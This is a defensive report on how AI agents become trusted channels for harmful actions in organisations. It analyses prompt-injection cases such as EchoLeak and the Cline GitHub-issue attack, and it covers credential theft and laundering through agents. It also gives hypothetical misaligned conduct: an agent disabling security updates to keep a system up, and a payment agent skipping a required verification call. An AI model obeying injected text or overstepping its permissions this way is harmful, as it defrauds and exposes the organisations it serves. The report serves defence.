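# AI agents as trusted channels for harmful actions inside organisations

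## What makes an AI agent a trusted channel inside an organisation?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions such as sending a message, editing a file or making a payment. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers, search internal records and write software. An agent needs access to the organisation's systems to do this work, so it receives accounts and network permissions. Colleagues also get used to acting on what it sends them. Over time it becomes a trusted channel, which is a route by which systems and people accept actions with less checking because of who or what carries them. For example, a company's payment system would refuse a stranger's direct request for money, but it may accept a payment from an agent that submits forty a day without further checks, even if a stranger's email prompted it.

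*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how the parts of an agent fit together. The model plans the next step. A harness, ordinary software wrapped around the model, turns the model's output into an action and feeds the result back in, and the loop repeats. Further software, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and to memory. The model only produces text. The software around it carries out the actions and holds the credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity or a permission to a computer system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent permissions, points out that one action can involve four separate parties: the user who wanted something done, the model that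 chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. Most problems arise from the gaps between these parties.

The supply of tools for AI agents is one measure of how fast agents are spreading. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. That figure does not show how many organisations run agents. The evidence on how organisations identify their agents is mostly qualitative. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, describes people handing agents their own personal and work credentials as a common pattern, but gives no percentage. Microsoft (2026), which sells both a product for building agents and security software for finding badly configured ones, reports that it repeatedly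 sees agents with excessive permissions or no sign-in requirement, but does not say how many.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can run under its user's account, its own account, or the credentials of whoever built it. The choice determines what the agent can access and what investigators will later find in the audit log, which records what each account did and when.

The quickest setup is to run the agent as the user. Someone gives the agent a password, or installs it on a laptop under their own account, and it can do everything that person can do. The log records only the person. If someone later disputes a payment or a deletion, nobody can tell from the log whether the employee or the agent was responsible. NIST warns that this is a particular problem in finance and health care, where organisations need proof of who did what.

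A more careful version of this arrangement relies on delegation, the passing of limited authority from a person or organisation to an agent, or from one agent to another. The agent signs in under its own identity but on behalf of a user, and the system can record both. *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber's write-up for the security company Red Canary, examines real log entries of this from May 2026. In the test scenario, an agent sent an outside executive an email with "invoice" in the subject line, on behalf of an employee. The agent could do only what its own permissions and the employee's roles both allowed, and both identities appeared in the mail log. But the network address in that entry belonged to Microsoft, and Graeber had to match three separate logs to find the true address and work out which agent had sent the message. Graeber also had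 to infer from a combination of fields that the agent was acting for someone else, because no single field stated it.

An agent with its own account ought to be easier to trace. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, recommends giving every agent a distinct identity, with baseline rights kept separate from any it borrows from a user. But according to Microsoft, the activity logs for its main programming interface do not currently separate agents from other identities. An agent's requests are logged as an application's, or as a user's if the agent has a user account. Agent sign-ins can also appear in any of Microsoft's four types of sign-in log. An investigator can join the records to work out which activity was an agent's, but has to know to do so.

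Actions are harder to trace when agents, scripts and people share one technical account. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a failure in which an invoice agent has broad access to financial systems, and an attacker steers it into altering supplier records and starting fraudulent payments. Because the agent works under a shared account, nobody can tell from the log whether a human, a program or an agent acted.

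In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming, a builder can leave their own credentials in the agent's tools. Everyone who uses the agent then acts with the builder's permissions, even if their own are far more limited. The connected services authenticate the builder, so their logs will tend to show the builder's name for actions the builder never requested and may not know about. Microsoft says this setup often happens by accident, because someone chose the convenient option during testing and then published the agent.

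Organisations also have a practical reason to give agents some authority that does not depend on a person being present. Microsoft's documentation warns that if administrators forbid agents from using their builders' credentials, every tool call needs a live user to sign in, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working.

Under any of these arrangements, permissions tend to accumulate. Security teams try to follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an account only the permissions its task needs. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, an article promoting the author's own design for managing agents' credentials, Hartman observes that each of an agent's credentials can satisfy this rule while the agent's combined permissions do not. An agent with modest rights in email, cloud storage, a code repository and a ticketing system has a combined reach that no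 traditional service account would have had. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at deployment.

### Laundering and the confused deputy

Laundering, in this setting, means passing an action through a trusted channel so that its true source, which the receiving system would have refused, goes unseen or unchecked. A case counts as laundering if it meets three conditions:

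- The receiving system or person would refuse the true source if it asked directly.
- The same system or person accepts the action when it comes from the agent.
- Nothing that reaches the receiving end distinguishes an action the agent carries for the true source from one it carries for its proper user.

An employee with full payment rights who tells an agent to pay a friend is committing fraud, but this is not laundering under the test, because the payment system would have accepted the payment from the employee anyway. Laundering also does not occur if the payment system receives the name of the user behind each request and checks that user's own permissions, because it then rejects requests from anyone without payment rights.

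The last condition surprises people most often, since the receiving system may have checked identity correctly. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text from a stranger asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but the original limit, to read and summarise only, is lost in the handoff. The payment service receives a valid credential, authenticates the caller correctly and makes the payment. It cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

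Computer scientists have known a version of this problem for decades. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging notes. When the company's engineers wanted statistics on how customers were using the programming language, they had the compiler write these to a file in its own system directory and gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

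The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place to write the debugging notes. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

All three conditions hold. The customer had no right to change the billing file, the compiler did, and the operating system treated the request as the compiler's. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, and the term is still used. It means a program that someone leads into using its own authority for a person who lacks it.

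The story is useful because the mistake was hard to locate. As Hardy tells it, the code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when the engineers wrote it, and became wrong only when they gave the compiler its extra permission. The obvious patches did not work. A ban on writing to the system directory would have blocked people with legitimate business there, and a list of forbidden file names would have needed an update whenever anyone added a sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the customer who ran it and some from the company, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file.

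The engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities. But some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and things other than files also needed protecting. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Under that design, customers give the compiler a capability for their own output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, even if they know the file's name.

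### What changes with a language model

An AI agent that reads outsiders' email while holding company credentials also serves two masters. Hardy's compiler kept the file name it received separate from the instructions it ran on, but a language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from the material it is working on. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model takes in the developer's instructions and the document as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

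Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the application.

Databases had a similar-looking flaw called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent this by making the database engine treat a user's input as data no matter what it contains. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, and calls them an "inherently confusable deputy". Training and filtering can lower the odds of a successful attack, but on this view designers should assume that some attacks will get through and should limit what the agent can do when one does.

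Surapani and colleagues identify further differences from Hardy's case. A model's choices are probabilistic, so the same request may produce different actions. Authority passes along a chain of people, agents and services, whereas Tymshare's case involved one compiler and one operating system. The attacker's request is hidden in a document or email, while the Tymshare customer had to type an explicit command. Capabilities would still help, because an agent cannot misuse a permission it does not hold. They help less when the agent's job requires it to read strangers' email and also send money, because it must then hold both permissions, and it decides how to use them by reading text.

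### Where the trust sits, and how misuse begins

An organisation trusts an agent most obviously by giving its account access to files, records and functions. It may also trust the agent's network traffic. Firewalls and similar controls often let addresses, accounts or programs on an allowlist through without further checks, and the agent's connections may be on that list. Where an agent writes or deploys software, the organisation also trusts its code changes. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent that runs on an engineer's reused credentials and puts unapproved changes into live systems, leaving only ambiguous logs.

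An agent's messages are easy to overlook because sending them needs no special permission. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it. An attacker who gains control of one minor tool in that agent's workflow can then modify contracts and approve payments, leaving "audit logs that appear legitimate", which delay discovery. People presumably come to trust an agent in the same way when its messages have been right for months.

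An outsider can misuse any of these by persuading the agent, typically through prompt injection. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it.

It can also start when an outsider takes over an account with access to the agent and asks it for things. A dishonest employee with few permissions can do much the same. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a worker outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install security updates and slips in a request to delete the firewall's logs. The agent has broad write access and does both. An attacker can also steal the agent's own keys and act under its name without going through the model, which bypasses any restraint the model learned in training.

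An agent can also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers and users did not intend, without an attacker directing it. The Directorate's guidance imagines a mundane case in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

### An invented payment agent

A hypothetical company's accounts department runs a payment agent. The agent has its own account, reads email from suppliers, looks up supplier records and submits payments of up to 10,000 euros without human approval. It cannot edit the supplier records; a clerk does that after phoning the supplier on the number already on file. But the payment system accepts any bank account number the agent submits. The company then receives an email asking it to change a supplier's bank details.

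Suppose a fraudster wrote the email. The fraudster has no account at the company and no inside help. The agent reads the email, treats it as an instruction, and submits the supplier's next payment, for 8,000 euros, to the new bank account. The clerk would have caught the fraud with one phone call. The request reaches the payment system from its usual agent, names a known supplier and is within the limit.

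Suppose the fraudster has instead taken over the account of a purchasing officer, who can ask the agent to pay invoices but cannot make payments. Writing as the officer, the fraudster forwards the email and tells the agent to use the new details. Better logging is of limited help here, because a log that records both the agent and the user it acted for will list the officer, who had no part in the request.

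In the variant without an attacker, the email is genuine and the supplier has changed banks. The clerk is on leave, and the accounts department has told the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. The agent pays into the new account without waiting for the phone call. The money may well reach the right company, but nobody gave permission to skip the check, and the payment system could not detect that the agent had skipped it. The laundering test fits this case less neatly than the other two because there is no outsider to refuse, though the company would have refused the payment if it had been labelled as unverified.

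The log would show almost the same entry each time, a payment of 8,000 euros from the payment agent to a supplier. If the agent ran on the credentials of the developer who built it, the developer's name would appear in the log in all three variants.

### Three kinds of defence

Insider-threat monitoring means watching accounts with legitimate access for signs of misuse. Zero-trust architecture is a security design in which the system checks every request against policy, regardless of where on the network it comes from. Agent-specific access controls are identities, delegated permissions and per-action rules designed for AI agents.

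Organisations have long monitored insiders and have a fair amount of experience with zero trust, but controls for agents are much newer and the standards are still taking shape. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards and NIST's zero-trust guidance to agents inside companies. They asked industry such basic questions as how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need, and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorisation. The project's official page, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), now has a summary of the replies and still lists the project as soliciting comments.

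## How have attackers misused the access that AI agents hold?

Four public cases from 2025 and 2026 show how outsiders can reach data, accounts or money through an AI agent, or through the access an organisation gave it. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, text in an email caused the assistant to disclose data. Meta's support assistant gave impostors access to other people's Instagram accounts when they asked for it. In the thefts from customers of the Drift chat agent and from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers used stolen access, and the systems involved seem to have worked as designed.

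Not all of this is specific to AI. Companies have long given ordinary programs their own "service accounts" for jobs such as copying records between databases overnight. A service account runs fixed code, so an attacker can't persuade it to misuse its access, but can still steal its credentials or exploit a missing check. In the EchoLeak case, a service account with the same permissions would not have failed in the same way. In the Meta and Drift cases it mostly would have, and in the Binance case that depends on details that are still unclear.

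### EchoLeak: an email that deceived the assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, documents and chats. When someone asks about a contract, for example, Copilot searches the material that person has permission to open and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could get text into the model's input by sending the employee an email.

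*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on how separate weaknesses in agents combine, divides the attack into four parts: the attacker's email, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in text it had retrieved, and a way to send a request outside the organisation. The first two come with any useful office assistant. In the researchers' controlled test, Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that an attacker could observe.

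The attacker needed only the employee's email address. The employee did not have to click on anything, so *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, calls it a "zero-click" exploit. The study also describes it as the first of its kind in a real production system.

The case easily passes the laundering test. Microsoft's servers would have denied the outsider access if they had requested the organisation's files directly. The servers released the same material to Copilot because it was searching with an employee's permissions, and the search resembled any other that the employee might have started. Copilot was a confused deputy, and it could leak more when its user had access to more files.

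On the standard severity scale of 0 to 10, Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both recorded that an attacker could exploit it over a network without any privileges or any action by the user.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in its own hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. The case is therefore good evidence that such an attack was possible, but not that anyone was harmed by one. The fix dealt only with this chain of steps, not with prompt injection in general.

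An ordinary program running under a service account would not have failed in this way. If it had indexed the same mailbox for employee searches, it would have had similar access and processed the same email, but it would only have stored the attacker's sentences as text. Mail software has had flaws that let a malformed message run code, but developers can usually fix those, as they can SQL injection.

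### Meta's support assistant: a reset link for anyone who asked

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Its product page promised "Solutions, not just suggestions". 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Meta said the assistant would be able to reset passwords and perform other critical account maintenance.

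Anyone who receives a password reset link can choose a new password and take over the account, so a service normally sends the link only to an address it already has on file for the owner. High Touch Support, Meta's tool for people locked out of Instagram, did not enforce this rule. Attackers could request a reset for someone else's account and have the link sent to an address not linked to that account. They did not need the victim's password or access to the victim's email.

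Here Meta trusted the assistant's authority over other people's accounts and did not check the link's destination. Meta told Maine's attorney general in a breach notice that 20,225 people were affected, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* treats that number as an upper limit.

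The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. When 404 Media reported on the method, Telegram groups for hackers and security researchers had been sharing videos and screenshots of it for several days. People who had lost their accounts complained that they could not escalate the problem to a human. This may have slowed discovery, because the owner of a stolen account is often the first to know about the theft, and a company that routes complaints through an automated assistant can miss an early warning about the assistant itself.

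Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the manipulated links and made affected users reset their passwords. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* adds that the company began a full review of the recovery process. GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot* reports that Meta also promised to fix the email address check before relaunching the tool.

Sources differ on whether the AI was at fault. Much of the press coverage describes hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta, which has an interest in defending its AI product, says the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" left the email address unverified (Help Net Security, *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*). The two versions are compatible. The attackers asked for a reset, the assistant passed on the request, and the software that should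 have rejected the address did not. If that is right, the attackers made a routine request while pretending to be the account's owner, and didn't need hidden instructions to deceive the model.

If Meta's explanation is correct, a service account or a plain web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links to the same addresses. The assistant may still have contributed indirectly, because a company that connects an agent to an existing function often builds a new way into that function, which needs every check the old one had.

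A human support worker handling these requests might have noticed that the addresses did not match, but fraudsters have long talked support staff into handing over phone numbers and accounts. This check is safest in the software that sends the link, where it applies no matter who or what made the request.

### Drift: stolen tokens and an agent that took no part

Drift, which Salesloft owned in 2025, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass likely buyers to the sales team. To do this, it connected to its customers' other systems, particularly Salesforce, where many businesses keep records about their own customers. Each business that made this connection gave Drift an access token, a credential that lets one program access another's data without a person signing in each time.

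Thieves obtained these tokens and used them directly. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, reported that the thieves exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. Google told reporters that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The thieves then searched the exported records for further secrets, such as passwords and keys to cloud services.

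Salesloft later published findings from an investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025, and then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The tokens were valid and belonged to an application that Salesforce's customers had approved, so Salesforce answered the queries.

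The victims could not easily detect the theft. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said it learned of the problem on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. The thieves had finished copying its data six days earlier. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen material, which was mainly customer support tickets. It replaced all of them and reported no sign of misuse.

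Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. Google meanwhile found that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

The thieves needed only the tokens and never used Drift's language model, so an ordinary service account would have failed in the same way. Any program that stored such tokens for hundreds of companies would have been an equally attractive target. AI matters here mainly because it was one reason so many businesses had given one vendor standing access to their customer records.

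An old defence, accepting connections only from an allowlist of network addresses, also worked. Okta, which sells identity software, said this stopped the thieves when they tried to enter its Salesforce system with a genuine Drift token. The same control would have done little against EchoLeak's first steps, because Copilot itself searched the files from where it normally runs.

### Binance: a preliminary account of a $6.3 billion theft

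On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, suggested that an attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop, gained access to a service container (a packaged program running on the company's servers) and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. A longer report on 3 November traced the intrusion back to June and said that an internal AI tool was involved.

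This longer account is still preliminary and comes from Binance, the victim. Binance plans to invite independent experts to review the incident but has given no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, which denies involvement.

As Binance tells it, the attack had four stages:

- **June.** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets searched online for an AI coding product and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. But the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
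- **September.** Someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer on a genuine job platform. After interviews for a job that did not exist, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment to a work computer. It contained malicious code, which Binance's security software failed to detect.
- **20 October.** From a compromised computer, the attackers used internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one of them they found a token with permission to deploy containers.
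- **29 October.** The attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. In four minutes they moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then took other currencies, including about 18,270 bitcoin.

The transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process. Binance found no evidence that any wallet's private key, the secret needed to authorise transfers from it, had leaked. The thieves apparently did not need to steal the keys, because they could get the signing service to use them. This is the clearest example in the incident of laundering a harmful action through a trusted channel, which here was an ordinary piece of software.

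Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to cover the losses. It rebuilt the affected wallet system and its internal AI tools, replaced devices and disabled the related credentials. By early November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or blocked. The company announced on 26 November that it had restored withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026). It also plans to spend more on AI-enabled detection and set up a fund for security research, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

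### How much did Binance's AI tool matter?

Some coverage gives AI a larger role in the theft than Binance's account supports. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the hackers used an internal AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. But the same article dates the use of the tool to 20 October, nine days before the theft, and attributes the theft to stolen credentials. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", the practice of writing software by describing it to an AI. This refers to the download in June. The engineer was looking for an AI product, but a tampered installer caused the damage, and any popular software could have served as bait.

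Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only novelty in the attack was the use of Binance's own AI tool. Segal said the other steps did not require a model and relied on familiar methods: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

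According to the published sequence of events, the attackers first compromised an engineer's computer through a fake interview. The AI tool then helped them move from that computer to two others. Stolen credentials gave them access to the signing service, and they did not need the AI tool to move the money.

Segal also called this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That claim is harder to accept as stated, because attackers had misused Meta's support assistant on a large scale only months before. It is more plausible if limited to tools for employees, which attackers can reach only after breaking in.

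Perhaps the tool was new but not very important. The attackers might have reached the two computers by another route, and nothing published so far rules this out. Binance rebuilt its AI tools after the theft, which suggests that it took their role seriously, but a company in its position would probably rebuild anything the attackers had touched.

The October step is hard to interpret mainly because the descriptions of it are so brief. Neither EconoTimes nor Constantin explains what the tool was, what permissions it had or whether it could take actions on its own. The most natural reading seems to be that it accepted requests from the engineer's computer and carried them out as it would have for the engineer, in which case it worked as designed for someone holding stolen access. But the attackers could also have deceived the model into exceeding its limits, or used it only to look up information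 that helped them plan their next move.

These possibilities lead to different answers about service accounts. Many companies run ordinary software that lets staff manage colleagues' computers remotely. If Binance's tool had similar reach, that software would have helped the attackers just as much, and the remedy is to restrict what one engineer's session can do to a colleague's machine. If the attackers had to persuade the model, the failure was closer to EchoLeak. In either case, the token with deployment permissions was an ordinary credential with too much authority, and it would have been just as dangerous in a company with no AI tools.

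The case also exposed a human weakness in detection. Segal pointed out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. The suggested remedy is for companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

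## How have an agent's network traffic, code changes and messages been used as cover?

Attackers can also exploit an organisation's trust in AI without taking over an agent's accounts. Firewalls let through connections to well-known AI services, software projects accept routine changes from bots with little review, and staff read an assistant's summary instead of the email it summarises. Attackers have used network traffic and code changes in this way against real organisations, but nobody has confirmed that they deceived an AI model with either. Researchers have deceived models that summarise emails, but only in tests. In each case, some evidence of the true source remained, usually where nobody was checking at the time.

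### Network traffic

Malware inside a company's network usually needs to contact its operators for instructions. Defenders often catch it then, because the infected computer connects to an outside address that has no business purpose. A connection to an AI service rarely stands out in this way, because employees use such services all day and the company's own agents contact one every time the model plans a step. Check Point, a security company, observes that this traffic blends into normal activity as more companies adopt and trust AI services. Blocking these connections would also stop the company's agents from working.

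In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated an intrusion at an unnamed organisation. The attackers had kept their access for several months, apparently for espionage. The team found malware, which it called SesameOp, that communicated with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API, a programming interface developers used to build AI agents on OpenAI's models. The attackers used the API to store encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The malware retrieved the commands, ran them on the victim's computers and stored the results in the same account.

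The attackers used OpenAI's reputation as cover, because on the network an infected computer looked much like one running an ordinary AI application. They did not need a prompt injection or a flaw in OpenAI's software, and Microsoft describes the technique as a misuse of built-in features. No AI model took part in the attack. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated together and confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any of OpenAI's models.

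Like the thieves at Binance, the attackers were already well inside the network before they used OpenAI's service. They had malicious programs running on the network's machines and internal relays for passing commands between them. The service gave them a quiet way to keep directing these programs from outside. Microsoft does not say whether the victim had put OpenAI on an allowlist, or how long SesameOp itself had been running. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers see AI traffic as useful cover, but weaker evidence about how any particular firewall rule failed.

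The idea is also older than AI agents. Check Point notes that attackers have long hidden their communications in email, cloud storage and collaboration tools. SesameOp would have worked in a company with no agents, provided its computers could reach OpenAI. But agents probably make this type of traffic harder to recognise as suspicious, because a server contacting an AI service at three in the morning, which would once have looked odd, now looks like a scheduled agent.

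The SesameOp malware ran inside Microsoft Visual Studio utilities, which are programming tools, that the attackers had tampered with. Investigators found it on the infected computers by looking for other Visual Studio utilities that were loading unusual code. A firewall can show where a connection is going, but security software on the computer can also record which program opened it. Microsoft has since given its customers a search that lists which programs on their devices contact OpenAI, and on how many days. The search is most useful to an organisation that already knows which of its programs are supposed to do so.

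OpenAI disabled the access key and account that the attackers were believed to have used, and had already planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026. Microsoft advised organisations to review their firewall logs and limit outgoing connections to unauthorised services. Neither step removes the problem, because an attacker can open another account with a service that the company needs to keep using. In February 2026 Check Point showed in a controlled test that AI assistants with web access could also carry such messages. It had not seen attackers do this, but Microsoft changed Copilot in response to the test.

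### Code changes: the Cline release

Most software projects depend on hundreds of outside components and receive a steady flow of bug reports and proposed changes. To keep up, some projects use bots that propose component updates, and a growing number use AI agents to sort bug reports or review code. This work is repetitive and usually harmless, so people stop looking at it closely.

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant whose makers have announced 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new "issue", a bug report or request that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The agent could run commands, and it worked in the same automated system that built Cline's releases.

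*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how a stranger could make the Cline project's agent run commands by putting a prompt injection in an issue. The attacker could then move from the agent's job to the one that published Cline's nightly test versions and steal its tokens, which could also publish ordinary releases. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command every time.

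Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline, but got no substantive reply. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials the same day. The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to hold publishing tokens for Cline that still worked, and Khan passed the warning on. Cline answered on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, and that it had checked all releases published between 21 December and 9 February and found no unauthorised ones.

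Cline later told Khan that it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2026-1380*, the program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as withdrawn seven minutes later.

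The exposure lasted about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The harm seems to have been small, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, rated the overall impact as low. But whoever held the token could have added something much more harmful to the release.

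### Did the thief get in through Cline's agent?

Khan's tests showed that the agent would follow a stranger's instructions, and Cline confirmed that the unauthorised release used a token it had meant to revoke after Khan's disclosure. Nobody has confirmed that the thief obtained the token through the agent.

Some evidence supports that link. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release process between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a research tool that Khan had published earlier, so someone had probably tampered with the process before the flaw became public. Khan calls the agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The Hacker News describes the attack that Khan had warned about and says "this is exactly what happened", but its evidence is the use of the stolen token, which the thief could have taken in some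 other way. The agent was probably the route, though Cline's published statements do not settle the question.

The attacker used Cline's token to publish the harmful version of Cline directly to the npm registry, without going through the agent. The registry would have rejected the release without that token. Developers' computers then installed it because it was published under a familiar name. The Drift thefts were similar in that a stolen credential was enough.

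There were several warnings. The failed nightly runs were visible two weeks before the release, and the anonymous message arrived a week before it. On the day of the release, Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. Plate advised developers to watch for a package that suddenly lacks an attestation, a signed record of where and how its publisher built it. A stolen token can publish a package without an attestation, and most people who install an update never check for one.

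Cline removed the agent and stopped its release process from reusing files stored by other automated jobs. It also made its build system prove its identity to npm for each release, instead of relying on a long-lived token that someone could steal. Cline acknowledged that its response to Khan's first report had been unacceptable and promised to handle such reports faster.

### Code changes: bots that install updates

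On 31 March 2026 attackers used an npm account they had taken over to publish malicious versions of axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use to make web requests. The main malicious version was available for about three hours, according to Datadog, a monitoring and security company.

Bots spread the malicious version quickly. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *Supply chain attacks every other morning* that the first public project it saw adopt the version did so five minutes after release. The change came from Dependabot, a GitHub bot that looks for new versions of a project's components. It normally proposes each update as a pull request, a change that someone must merge before it takes effect, but many projects let another automated rule do the merging. In one of them, a bot proposed the malicious update 40 minutes after its release, and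 automation merged it 16 minutes later.

GitGuardian's most striking figure is that about 60% of a set of automated updates to the malicious version were merged. It is easy to misread this as the share that went through without any human action, which was much lower:

| Updates to the malicious axios versions in public projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects that made the update | at least 895 |
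| Updates still available for GitGuardian to analyse | 527 |
| Of those, made through a pull request | 214 |
| Of those, proposed by a bot | 154 |
| Of those, merged into the main version of the code | 95 |
| Of those, merged by a bot with no human action | 50 |

The 60% figure is 95 out of 154. Only 50 of the 154, about a third, went through with no human involvement. GitGuardian makes this unclear in its conclusion by describing changes going through "without a single human approval".

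People presumably merged the other 45 pull requests. These may be more worrying, because people had a chance to stop the update and did not, perhaps because they were tired of approving so many like it. GitGuardian argues that developers implicitly trust pull requests from familiar bots but not those from people, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from these figures. People opened the remaining 60 pull requests, and GitGuardian does not say how many of those were merged. In another 313 cases, a person or an automated tool added the update to the code without a pull request.

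These bots were not AI agents. Dependabot opened 111 of the 154 pull requests, and a similar tool called Renovate opened 30. Both follow fixed rules and do not need a language model to decide whether to propose an update. Nobody deceived the bots, which worked as their owners had configured them, with a package from its usual source.

GitGuardian also helped investigate a case that did involve an AI agent. During a similar attack on LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, a coding agent decided to update the components of an experimental project. The update installed the malicious version of LiteLLM, which then ran. The project was outside the monitored part of the company's network, and the infection was discovered only because a computer was under unusual load. An agent of this type can install any software it selects for a task, in places where nobody has set up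 the usual checks.

StepSecurity says its automated analysis rejected the malicious version of axios as soon as it appeared. Among other signs, the package listed a new component that none of axios's code used, and it lacked the usual entry in the list of changes. Reporting the package to the npm registry was harder than detecting it. Joe Desimone, a researcher at the security company Elastic, emailed npm's security address, but the message bounced. The registry's reporting page then returned an error, so Desimone posted publicly on social media to reach a person.

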